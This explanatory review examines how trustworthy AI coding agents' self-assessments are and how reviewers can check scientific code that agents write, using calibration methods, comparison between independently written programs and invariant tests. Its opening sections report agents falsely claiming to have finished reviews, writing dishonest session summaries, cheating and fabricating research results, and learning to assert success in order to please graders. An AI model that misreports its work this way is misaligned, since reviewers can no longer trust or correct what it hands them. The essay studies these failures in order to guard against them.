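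Smyth and colleagues describe two ways a model could learn to claim falsely that it has finished a task. The grader may be unable to tell finished work from a convincing account of it, so the model learns to produce the account. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the model always finishes them, which makes "I have completed the review" always true during training. The model then never learns to say anything else, and repeats the sentence later on a job it hasn't finished. They did not test either explanation, and both would produce the false claims they saw.

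There is some direct evidence that training against a grader can produce unearned claims of success. OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from an AI grader without making the predictions more accurate. It hasn't been shown that such training accounts for most of the overconfidence of today's coding agents.

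OpenAI tried to correct o3's behaviour by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work. In 94% of their incomplete reviews, the models either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. Perhaps the training taught them to admit failure on impossible tasks, but not to admit stopping early on tasks they could have finished.

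Lack of skill could also explain why the models rank patches poorly, but not why their average confidence is so high. A model that can't tell good patches from bad could still be well calibrated if its confidence in each patch equalled its overall success rate. The high averages might come from training, or from models lacking an accurate estimate of their own success rates.

### Whether newer models are better

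How far coding agents overestimate their own success depends on the test. Anthropic measured how honestly its models summarise a coding session in which tests fail and features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card (the safety document released with a model), reports that 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries were dishonest, compared with 3.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.6% for Fable 5. Sonnet is a smaller model than the other two, so this isn't a clean comparison of generations, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

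Fable 5 did much worse in the file-review experiment. It left at least one file unread in 53 of 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53. In Anthropic's test, the failures appear in the session the model has to summarise, whereas in the file reviews nothing failed and the agent had to keep track of what it hadn't done. Newer Claude models may have become honest about visible failures without becoming good at noticing omissions. A silent error in scientific code is more like an omission, because no failed test reveals it.

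Smyth and colleagues found no sign that the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were more candid about incomplete reviews. But all of these models came from roughly the same period, so the experiment shows how common the problem was in mid-2026 and offers little evidence about whether it had been worse before.

OpenAI's evidence points the other way from Anthropic's. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the model goes beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI also admits in the card to "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results", as quoted by R&D World. Such cases were rare. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the highest rate in OpenAI's chart was about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from its employees' work. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim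 in 37% of reports. The two figures are compatible because OpenAI was counting misconduct, while Yang and colleagues were counting any statement that the record didn't support.

Yang and colleagues also note that, in the analysis of 20,574 sessions, inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the problems developers raised. Agents may have been making more false claims, but they may equally have been making fewer mistakes of other kinds, or developers may have started checking those reports.

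Models have become more capable, and that alone can reduce overconfidence. An agent that always gives itself a 75% chance of success is overconfident by 40 points if it succeeds 35% of the time, but not at all if it succeeds 75% of the time. The best models now pass about 80% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks, so repeating Kaddour and colleagues' experiment there might show little overconfidence, even if the models were no better at judging their own work. The agents judging the work would still need to identify the remaining failures.

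People also give better models harder work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that between January and July, OpenAI researchers' agents succeeded more often at tasks of several lengths, while the researchers gave them increasingly complex ones. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the figures exclude uncertain cases. The figures describe what agents could do with help. OpenAI did not record how often an agent had already declared the task finished when the researcher stepped in.

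## Whether an agent's confidence can show reviewers where to look

Confidence scores that are too high can still save a reviewer time if correct work scores higher than incorrect work, as the comparison of agents A and B showed.

Suppose agents submit 100 changes to a program, 30 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check only 30 changes but recognises every error she reads. If she picks changes at random, she finds 9 wrong ones on average. If she checks the 30 with the lowest confidence scores, and 18 of those are wrong, she finds all 18. Finding that many at random would take about 60 checks. The other 12 wrong changes are among the 70 she accepts without reading, so about 17% of those 70 are wrong.

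Finding 18 requires a fairly good score, with an AUROC of about 0.80 if the scores of correct and wrong changes follow bell curves of equal width. The table gives the result for other values.

| AUROC | Wrong changes found in 30 checks | Wrong changes left unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (chance) | 9 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.64 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 16 | 14 |
| 0.80 | 18 | 12 |
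| 1.00 (perfect) | 30 | 0 |

The judges in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment reached 0.64 at best, so in a batch like this the reviewer would find about four more errors by using their scores than by choosing what to check at random.

Reviewers usually have no confidence score to work from. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study of how people review agents' changes to several files at once, argues that reviewers can't match their effort to the risk because the agent doesn't show how confident it was in each part. It attributes much of the mental strain of reviewing to this gap, and less to how hard the code is to read. Risk also depends on what an error would damage, which a confidence score doesn't measure. An equation with a 5% chance of being wrong may deserve attention before a plot label with a 40% chance.

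### Recalibration corrects the numbers but not the order

Someone with a record of an agent's past confidence scores and outcomes can correct its overconfidence without retraining the model. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) names three standard methods and describes them as partial corrections.

Temperature scaling divides the logarithm of the odds (the log-odds) by a constant. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and dividing the log-odds by two takes the square root of the odds, giving 3 to 1, or 75%. However large the constant, a score of 90% never falls below 50%, so an agent that always states 90% and succeeds 35% of the time will still look overconfident. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the log-odds, so it can move a score from 90% to 35%. Isotonic regression replaces each range of scores with the success rate observed in that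 range, while ensuring that a higher score never maps to a lower rate.

With corrected scores, the reviewer can estimate how many errors remain in the changes she doesn't read. If the 70 unread changes have an 83% chance of being correct on average, she should expect about 12 to be wrong. But she would still read the same 30, because none of these methods reverses the order of two scores.

Recalibrating an agent's confidence separately for each kind of work can change the order of review. Suppose an agent states 80% confidence in its ports, 90% of which turn out to be correct, and 85% confidence in its new statistical methods, only half of which are correct. After recalibration, reviewers would read the new methods before the ports. The improvement comes from knowing which kind of work each change is, which a maintainer can usually tell without asking the agent.

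### Scoring the whole run

*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) tries to get a better ranking from the record of how the agent worked. Its method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens as it writes. When several tokens are plausible, the model assigns each a lower probability than it would assign to a single clear candidate.

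Looking only at the end of a run can be misleading. If a task has ten independent parts and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right, even if it is 95% confident at the last step. HTC therefore summarises the whole run in 48 numbers:

- 19 describe how the probabilities change, such as whether the model's preferred tokens become more or less probable between the first step and the last.
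- 14 describe the first and last steps on their own.
- 10 describe how steady the probabilities are within and across steps.
- 5 describe length, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

A logistic regression turns these numbers into a score. It multiplies each feature *x* by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

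*C* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₄₈*x*₄₈ + *b*)).

Fitting the model means choosing weights that give high scores to past runs that succeeded and low scores to those that failed. A penalty on large weights keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in a small sample. One version, HTC-Reduced, uses a penalty that sets many weights to zero, leaving about 5 to 23 features, depending on the benchmark.

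Zhang and colleagues used up to 500 runs from each of eight benchmarks and tested the model only on runs it had not been trained on. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain factual questions. MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) test mathematics and specialist knowledge, and GAIA contains assistant tasks that require planning and tools. The agents wrote Python to use their tools, but Gemini 2.5 Pro graded only their final answers, by comparing them with the known ones. Its grades agreed with those of human experts in 90 to 95% of the cases the experts checked.

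The table gives the expected calibration error for three benchmarks, with the AUROC in brackets.

| Score | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence the agent states | 0.121 (0.655) | 0.454 (0.593) | 0.656 (0.614) |
| Token probabilities at the last step | 0.101 (0.699) | 0.424 (0.614) | 0.686 (0.604) |
| The same after temperature scaling | 0.071 (0.698) | 0.139 (0.610) | 0.436 (0.628) |
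| HTC-Reduced | 0.068 (0.752) | 0.102 (0.706) | 0.031 (0.644) |

The drop in calibration error on HLE from 0.656 to 0.031 is of little use to a reviewer. Judging from the published scores, the agent answered only about 10% of these questions correctly. Assigning 10% confidence to every answer, regardless of the run, would give a calibration error near zero but wouldn't help the reviewer tell right answers from wrong ones. Temperature scaling probably did badly here because it can't move a score from above 50% to below it.

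One of the paper's examples looks less impressive for the same reason. The agent gave a wrong frequency for the last note of the folk song "Hänschen klein". Its confidence at the last step was 97%, and HTC scored the run at 5%. But HTC's average score on HLE must be near 10%, so 5% is only somewhat lower than usual.

AUROC is a better guide for triage, and HTC improves it moderately. On SimpleQA, the reviewer in the earlier example would find about 16 errors using HTC, compared with about 13 using stated confidence. Across all eight benchmarks, HTC-Reduced's AUROC ranged from 0.644 on HLE to 0.816 on MATH500.

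HTC works less reliably on a benchmark it hasn't seen, and calibration and ranking can fail separately. A version trained on MMLU-Pro ranked HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE (0.645 against 0.644), but its calibration error was 0.504. A version trained on SimpleQA with all 48 features had a calibration error of only 0.093 on MATH500 but ranked the runs slightly worse than chance, at 0.473. A laboratory that uses a calibrator trained on other tasks would therefore have to check both calibration and ranking on its own work.

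Zhang and colleagues also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA. Its calibration error was lower than that of a model trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but it ranked the runs less well (0.647 against 0.686). The model trained on GAIA would therefore be the better choice for a reviewer deciding which runs to read.

HTC extracts its features in milliseconds and fits its model in under a second, so the main effort is finding out which past runs succeeded. It also needs token probabilities, which most commercial services don't provide. The experiments used models whose token probabilities were available, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and several open models, all now well behind the best coding agents.

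### Asking the agent at every step

When token probabilities aren't available, the remaining easy option is to ask the agent how confident it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) compared three ways of asking agents to state their confidence with every action. The tasks were shopping in a simulated store (WebShop), doing household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), and using copies of real websites (REAL). Modified versions of WebShop and ALFWorld left out details the agent needed.

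The models' stated confidence was far too high. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across the methods and benchmarks, and the other four models were overconfident too. But the confidence scores often ranked the runs well. GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.90 on WebShop and 0.85 to 0.95 on ALFWorld, depending on how Matsnev asked for it. On REAL, the AUROC ranged from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.73. Matsnev concludes that such scores are useful for ranking but should not be read as probabilities until they are recalibrated.

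The good rankings are less impressive because run length alone can produce similar ones. A whole run can be scored by multiplying the confidence values from all its steps. Matsnev replaced GPT-5.1's values with random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product still had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94 on ALFWorld. Multiplying by a number below 1 always makes the product smaller, so long runs get low scores whatever confidence the agent reports, and on ALFWorld the failed runs were longer. (Matsnev describes the score as a geometric mean, which would largely cancel this effect, but the reported calibration errors fit a plain product.) Using the step count alone gave an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99.

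On WebShop, the count reached only 0.74 to 0.84, and the final stated confidence did better under two of the three ways of asking for it. Stated confidence may therefore add some information on that benchmark. But anyone testing a confidence score on code should compare it with the length of the run, which takes no extra work to measure.

The length of an agent's run may be a poor guide to silent errors. An agent that can't find a mug keeps looking, so its failed run is long. But leaving a term out of an equation gives an agent no reason to take longer, and it may even finish sooner because it has less to write.

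One of Matsnev's methods also scores how incomplete the request is, from 0 (one correct interpretation) to 1 (critical details missing). At 0.5 or above, the agent must ask the user before acting. This could be useful in science, where a reviewer may need to know that the agent had to choose between two definitions. In the modified household tasks, such as "put a mug somewhere", GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on 48% of the incomplete requests, and 94% of its questions were justified. In the modified shopping tasks, it asked on only 10.5%. The missing details were simple, and a gap in a physical model would probably be harder to notice.

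Asking for more self-assessment might also make the agents worse at the task. The average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with the prompt that also asked about the request. Matsnev attributes the drop to the agent reasoning about uncertainty instead of the task, but with about 2,500 runs per method, a difference this small could be chance.

### Disagreement between sampled programs

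A reviewer can also look for a model's uncertainty without asking how confident it is, by having it write the same program several times. If two versions give different outputs for the same input, at least one of them must be wrong. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreements to measure error without a reference implementation.

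They define incoherence, *I*, as the probability that two independently written programs disagree on a randomly generated input. The error, *E*, is the probability that one such program gives the wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if at least one is wrong, and the chance of that is at most *E* + *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*, or *E* ≥ *I*/2.

If pairs of programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the average program must be wrong on at least 5%.

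Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each of 590 short Python tasks from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks. They ran the programs on about 1,000 generated inputs per task and compared the outputs, using the benchmarks' correct solutions only to check how well this method worked. Disagreement between outputs revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks where the programs made at least one error, and 66% of such tasks on HumanEval.

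Errors were less common when the programs agreed, but they still occurred. On MBPP tasks where the test found no disagreement, the outputs were wrong 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all the tasks. On HumanEval the figures were 5% and 11%.

The reason is that the inequality sets a minimum for the error but no maximum. Suppose a share *q* of the programs gives the same wrong answer to an input and the rest give the right one. Two random programs then disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 18% whether a tenth or nine-tenths of the programs are wrong, and zero when all of them are. Using models from different companies would help only partly, because they make many of the same mistakes.

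More programs reveal more errors, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task revealed 40% of the faulty tasks, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. The cost for the whole benchmark rose from under $2 to $44. That is affordable for short functions, but writing ten independent versions of RustQC could mean repeating Ewels' month of comparisons ten times. A laboratory could more realistically apply the method to just the few functions that do the scientific calculation.

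Valentin and colleagues prove that disagreement between programs never raises a false alarm, but the proof assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. Scientific programs often break this assumption. Two correct programs may round differently, use different random numbers or, like STAR and rustar-aligner, choose different positions for a read that fits several equally well.

A tolerance can restore the guarantee when answers differ because of rounding. If a correct answer may differ from the true value by at most 0.01, two correct programs can differ from each other by at most 0.02, so a larger gap proves that at least one is wrong. Someone who understands the calculation has to write separate rules for ties and random numbers.

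A disagreement between two programs gives the reviewer an input on which their answers differ, though it doesn't identify the faulty program. She can work out that case by hand or trace it through both programs, which is usually easier than reading all the code.

### What would carry over to scientific code

Zhang and colleagues, Matsnev, and Valentin and colleagues did not test their methods on scientific code. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HTC's AUROC of 0.706 there is encouraging, but answering a physics question is a different task from writing a simulation that runs correctly for every material. Similarly, according to the security study, most earlier work measured confidence in general tasks or in whether code functions, which left open whether that confidence is informative about security. Confidence could also relate differently to scientific correctness than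 to either functionality or security.

Recalibration and HTC also need past results labelled as right or wrong. A laboratory with a reference implementation can label hundreds of ported functions automatically, but it can also compare their outputs directly, so it hardly needs a confidence score. For new methods without a reference, an expert has to judge each result. At an assumed hour per result, 400 labels would take ten working weeks.

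The laboratory could train a calibrator on ports and use it on new methods, but HTC's uneven results on unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that this is risky. The labels may also be wrong. If an expert misses a silent error, she records a success, and the calibrator learns to give high scores to similar work.

A reviewer who reads only low-scoring changes never finds out how often the high-scoring ones fail. If she can check 30 changes per batch, she could use 25 checks on the lowest scores and five on changes drawn at random from the rest. Five checks are too few to tell her much about one batch, but 20 batches would give her 100, enough to reveal a large error rate in work she would otherwise have accepted unread.

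Comparing several programs needs no labels, so a laboratory could try it immediately. It should work best on slips that an agent makes in one attempt but not the next, such as a reversed sign or a wrong index. It might also expose an ambiguous specification, because the agent may interpret the specification differently from one attempt to another.

The tritium model from Idaho National Laboratory shows the limit of comparing independently written programs. If the model's source paper was only ambiguous about the healing of defects, some of ten such programs might have included the missing term for it, and the programs' predictions would have diverged as the simulated ceramic heated up. If the paper left the term out, all ten would probably have omitted it too, and their matching curves would have given a reviewer less reason to question the equation than the single curve did.

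## Whether passing tests show that the science is right

A wrong equation can pass other tests besides a comparison between programs. Every test compares some feature of a program's behaviour with a standard, and a scientist who relies on the test assumes that the faults she cares about would affect that feature. This assumption failed for bayesm, the statistics package in OpenAI's field report. The package's developers recorded which checks each fault had passed before another check exposed it.

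### What the bayesm rewrite had to match

bayesm fits Bayesian models, mainly of how consumers choose between products. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the unknown quantities before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior. Nobody can write down the posterior for most realistic models, so a program called a sampler produces thousands of random draws from it, and the analyst summarises the draws.

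Andrew Bai of the University of Chicago and Andrew Ho of OpenAI had GPT-5.2 rewrite the package in Rust, mostly by typing "continue" until the model reported that it had finished. Samplers use random numbers, so two correct ones never produce the same draws, and Bai and Ho compared averages instead. For each population-level coefficient, such as how much the average customer values a feature, they divided the difference between the old and new averages by the standard deviation of the old posterior. They counted a result above 0.25 as a failure.

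The main test used a survey in which 332 people each made 16 choices among five digital cameras. The largest gap in any run was 0.237, close to the limit. But the same comparison on eight processor threads instead of one gave 0.049, so most of the larger gap was probably random variation. The rewrite also reproduced the results of a published marketing study, a check that a person rather than the model had suggested.

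A quarter of a standard deviation is a reasonable limit on the error in an average. If the posterior is bell-shaped, a 95% interval shifted by that much still has about a 94% chance of containing the true value. But the criterion does not check the width of the posterior. A sampler with the right averages and half the correct spread would pass with a gap of zero, even though its "95%" intervals would contain the true value only about 67% of the time.

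### Three faults and the checks they passed

The agents then added two statistical methods to the package, and neither was right at first.

One extension added two samplers, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which use the slope of the posterior to make longer moves than bayesm's older samplers. Both need each parameter's variance to take long steps where the posterior is wide and short steps where it is narrow. The agent wrote a function that returned one divided by the variance instead.

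The new samplers passed tests on simulated consumer-choice models with four and eight coefficients. No average was off by more than 0.095 standard deviations, and both samplers were more efficient than the old one on the larger model. The parameters in these models all had similar variances, so the error of inverting the variances changed every step by about the same factor. The samplers automatically tune their overall step size, which cancelled this change.

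The fault showed up in a model of count data, where one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as the others. That parameter barely moved, while the others jumped from one side of the posterior to the other. Two convergence diagnostics revealed the problem. R̂, which compares the variation between separate runs of a sampler, or chains, with the variation within them, was 1.018 for NUTS and should be below 1.01. Effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would carry as much information, was 224 and should be above 400. When Bai and Ho made the sampler ignore its variance estimates, it could take steps about 30 times as long, which helped confirm the cause.

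In principle, wrong step lengths slow HMC without biasing it, so the averages were right wherever the sampler had time to converge. A separate fault in how NUTS built its path through the possible parameter values did bias the results. It affected a covariance parameter, which describes how people's preferences vary around the average. The tolerance covered only population averages, so a wrong covariance could not cause a failure. The convergence diagnostics looked excellent, with an R̂ of 1.001, but they compare chains with one another, and chains that share a bug can agree on the wrong answer. Simulation-based calibration exposed this fault.

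The other extension was a port of bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict each person's coefficients from characteristics such as where they live. On data from 946 bank customers, the port's predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's. But correlation ignores scale, so it would be exactly 1 even if every prediction were 9% too close to zero. The port's averages for 11 of the 14 coefficients were off by more than 0.25 standard deviations, and its average for the out-of-state bank coefficient was off by 1.20.

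The original pulls the trees' predictions toward zero by an amount that depends on how much each coefficient varies. The agent replaced this rule with one fixed number for every coefficient. Bai and Ho tried tighter and looser values, but none brought all 14 coefficients within the tolerance.

| Fault | Checks it passed | Check that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted variances in HMC and NUTS | Averages and convergence diagnostics on the consumer-choice models | Convergence diagnostics on the count model |
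| Wrong path construction in NUTS | Averages and convergence diagnostics | Simulation-based calibration of a covariance |
| Fixed shrinkage in the HART port | Correlation with the original's predictions | Average of each coefficient, compared with the original |

Comparing averages did not detect a biased covariance in one extension but detected the wrong shrinkage in the other, so no ranking of these checks from weak to strong would have helped. The evidence for the HART correction is weaker than for the other two corrections. The summary of corrected results shows that changing the old fixed number no longer affects the output. This confirms that the number is no longer in use, but not that all 14 coefficients now match the original.

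### How simulation-based calibration works

Simulation-based calibration tests a sampler on many synthetic datasets whose true parameters are known. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a true parameter value, *θ*\*, from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset, *y*, from the model with that value.
3. Run the sampler on *y* to get *L* draws from the posterior.
4. Count how many of the draws are below *θ*\*. This count is the rank of the true value, from 0 to *L*.

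The first two steps produce a particular pair of *θ*\* and *y* with probability *p*(*θ*\*)*p*(*y* | *θ*\*). By Bayes' rule,

*p*(*θ*\*) *p*(*y* | *θ*\*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*θ*\* | *y*).

The right-hand side describes the same pair in a different order: first a dataset, then a value from that dataset's posterior. So once the dataset is fixed, the true value is itself a random draw from the posterior, just like the *L* draws that a correct sampler returns. Nothing distinguishes it from the others. It is as likely to be the smallest of the *L* + 1 values as the largest or any in between, so every rank has probability 1/(*L* + 1). (This assumes independent draws. Successive draws from these samplers resemble one another, so testers usually keep only one draw in every few.)

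Suppose a tester runs 1,000 rounds with 99 draws in each. There are 100 possible ranks, and grouping them in fives gives a histogram with 20 bins. Each bin should contain about 50 ranks, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9.

Counts of 43 or 57 are therefore unremarkable, and even a correct sampler will typically have about one bin below 36 or above 64.

A sloping histogram means that the sampler's draws are biased in one direction. If they are too high, few of them fall below the true value, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down from left to right. If they are too low, it slopes up. A posterior that is too narrow gives a U shape, because the true value often lies above or below nearly all the draws. One that is too wide gives a hump in the middle.

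With enough rounds, the method can detect small errors. Suppose the posterior is bell-shaped and the draws are too high by a quarter of a standard deviation, the most that Bai and Ho's tolerance allows. About 82 ranks would then fall in the lowest bin, 4.6 standard deviations above the expected 50, and about 29 in the highest, 3 standard deviations below it.

For the covariance in bayesm, the histogram sloped before the correction and was roughly flat afterwards. Bai and Ho then tested every corrected sampler with 500 to 1,000 rounds per model, and all the histograms were consistent with uniform ranks. However, they pooled the checked parameters for each sampler, and opposite slopes can cancel when pooled. If one parameter is a quarter of a standard deviation too high and another is too low by the same amount, the lowest bin contains 82 + 29 = 111 ranks out of 2,000, compared with an expected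 100. A separate histogram for each parameter would avoid this.

A sampler can also pass while ignoring the data. If it returned draws from the prior, the true value and the draws would still come from the same distribution, and the ranks would be uniform. The method might also have missed the HART fault, which was found by comparing the port with the original. A port with the wrong shrinkage can be a correct sampler for a different model, and if the tester draws the true values from that model's prior, the histogram is flat.

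The total time depends on how long the sampler takes. The rewrite took 63 seconds for its shorter single-threaded camera run, so a thousand rounds at that speed would take about 18 hours. That is reasonable for a package that many people use, and the simulated datasets can be smaller than the camera survey to save time.

### Right results from wrong physics

A program's numbers can be right for the tested conditions even if the explanation for them is wrong. This matters because scientists use the explanation to decide where else a result should hold.

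Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism". Eulig gave coding agents a detector simulation built with Geant4, a program that simulates particles passing through matter. Muons and electrons give off light as they pass through ice, and a detector records when each photon arrives. The agents had to find out whether these arrival times could be used to tell muons from electrons.

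One known way to tell muons from electrons is to measure the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. A muon travels in a straight line and emits light at a fixed angle, so the light from one short stretch of its path arrives almost together. An electron sets off a shower of other particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds. When the particle passed 10 metres from the detector, the share was 37% for muons and 17% for electrons.

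Five agents received the research question with no hint about what to measure. Three computed a similar measure, but defined "early" as the first 20 to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres, this separated the particles strongly, with 92% of photons early for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents concluded that light from electrons has the sharper leading edge, but the opposite is true.

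The real cause was the number of photons. Electron events had about eight times as many, so they were more likely to include a rare late one. Suppose most of an event's photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds. If the last photon arrives at 12 nanoseconds, the first quarter of the event lasts 3 nanoseconds and includes only some of the photons. If the last one arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 15 nanoseconds and includes nearly all of them. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the difference disappeared, with 51% for each.

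A test on fresh data at 10 metres would have passed this measure. Only a change of distance exposed it.

Eulig found the pattern in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models. The conference abstract of *Position* gives 4 of 8 for Gemini, probably because it includes a run that the full paper counts as an ordinary failure because the separation the agent claimed did not hold up on its own data.

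The fourth Claude case came from a group of five agents whose instructions included a false statement about the physics. All five checked the statement against their data and rejected it. One of them then defended its preferred measure by claiming that muon photons were spread over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave 6.7. So an agent's willingness to correct its user is weak evidence that it has checked its own explanation.

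These counts show that the failure happens, but not how often. Even if the 20 Claude runs were a random sample of such work, 4 in 20 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Eulig classified all the runs himself. In the three open-ended cases, the agents included the flawed measure but presented a different one as their main result. All five agents that received the formula for the known measure used it correctly and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres.

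Eulig proposes a check that takes little effort. The reviewer uses the agent's explanation to work out which particle should score higher under conditions that the agent did not cite as support, then looks at the data for those conditions. This check flagged four of the seven cases, using data that the agents already had. Flagging the other three required a comparison with the known measure, which wouldn't be available for a new problem. Eulig designed the checks after seeing the cases, so flagging all seven is weak evidence of how well the checks would work on new ones. A wrong explanation can also lead to correct predictions under every condition tested.

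### Errors that recur in every run

*Toward AI-Agent-Driven Particle Transport Simulations* (2026) tested AI agents on PHITS, a program that simulates radiation passing through matter. In one task, the prompt left some choices open, so repeated runs used different targets. Each run found a proton energy that would carry the particles to the far edge of its own target, so the answers differed too. A run could finish without errors and have an acceptable statistical uncertainty, yet give no sign of the ambiguity. The researchers discovered it by comparing the runs and re-examining the agents' files, and the paper recommends independent repetition or human inspection of the files.

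*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), a study of clinical data analysis from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital, found that repeated runs often shared the same mistakes. The researchers used a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease of the retina. The original authors had released their data and code, so the researchers had a reference value for every number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked on the data in 27 independent runs, 18 of which involved carrying out a statistical analysis.

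In nine of the 18 runs, the agent first wrote its own analysis plan. Seven of these runs included 5,794 eyes in the first analysis instead of 5,978, because the agent used a strict inequality, such as "less than", where the original included the boundary value. The agent made this mistake in all six runs across two of Claude's three modes of use, so somebody who repeated the analysis in either mode would have got the same wrong count every time. When the researchers questioned the model separately, it could recall the published figure of 5,978, but it had not used that figure to check its work.

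Leaving out 184 eyes barely changed the median time for an eye to reach good vision, which was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every completed run, including those with the right number of eyes. This makes the median a worrying test, because a reader who checked only that figure would have had no reason to look at the code.

Another error mattered more. In the remaining nine runs, the agent received a detailed plan that said to leave the number of injections out of the statistical model and explained why. Every run that used the data structure described in the plan included it anyway. In the correct model, each additional five letters a patient could read on the eye chart at the start raised the rate of reaching good vision by an estimated 43%. Four of the eight runs that finished estimated 22 to 26%. The other four came close to 43% despite the error, so an accurate estimate did not show that the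 model was correct.

In one run, the agent's model looked better than the original. The agent had switched from R to Python and split the follow-up periods into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The model's concordance, which measures how well it ranks patients by when they reach the outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. A researcher hoping for a good model would probably have welcomed the higher concordance. The agent also reported that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this result paradoxical but went on to explain it.

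The study tested one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on one dataset, and stronger models were available. The researchers also found that the published analysis used as the reference did not account for patients who contributed both eyes, and that some variables violated an assumption of its statistical model. An agent that matched every published number would have reproduced these flaws. Agents almost never looked for such flaws unprompted, but they performed standard diagnostics in 17 of 18 runs when explicitly asked to. Instructing an agent to test a method's assumptions is therefore worthwhile, even when a reference exists.

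### How much passing tests prove in ordinary software

Ordinary software projects usually have better tests than research code does, and their maintainers usually know what a fix should do. Even there, passing the tests is far from enough to show that a fix is acceptable. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three established Python projects to review 296 AI-written fixes. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

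Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests.

For scientific work, "about half" is best read as a rough upper limit on how many of these fixes contained a real fault. The maintainers rejected some fixes that did not solve the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and code with those flaws can still produce correct scientific results. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which better models have since replaced.

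Tests seem to reject correct fixes less often than they pass incorrect ones. METR had the maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a valid fix for only one problem. This suggests that failing the tests is much stronger evidence that a fix is wrong than passing them is evidence that it is right.

### Tests when there is no reference implementation

A new method has no older program to compare its results with, but it must still obey the mathematics and physics it implements. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark of tasks from six scientific codebases, reports that agents could fix isolated bugs but struggled to preserve scientific invariants, the quantities or relationships that should stay the same. Tests of these invariants therefore target a real weakness in the agents' work.

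A small example shows what these tests can and can't find. Suppose an agent writes a program for the temperature of a thin metal rod. Let *u* be the temperature above that of the surrounding air. Heat spreads along the rod at a rate set by *D*, escapes into the air along its length at a rate set by *k*, and can't leave through the ends. The equation is

∂*u*/∂*t* = *D* ∂²*u*/∂*x*² − *ku*.

The agent could make a numerical mistake, such as using 2*D* instead of *D*, or it could leave out the term −*ku*, much as Claude left out the healing of defects in the tritium model.

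A conservation law gives the first test. Spreading only moves heat from one part of the rod to another, so the total heat, *H*, changes only through losses to the air:

d*H*/d*t* = −*kH*, and so *H*(*t*) = *H*(0)e^(−*kt*).

A program that omits the loss term fails a conservation test because its total stays constant when it should fall, but a program that doubles the diffusion coefficient *D* passes because spreading heat too fast doesn't change the total. More generally, a conservation test can't detect an error that keeps the total correct but distributes it wrongly.

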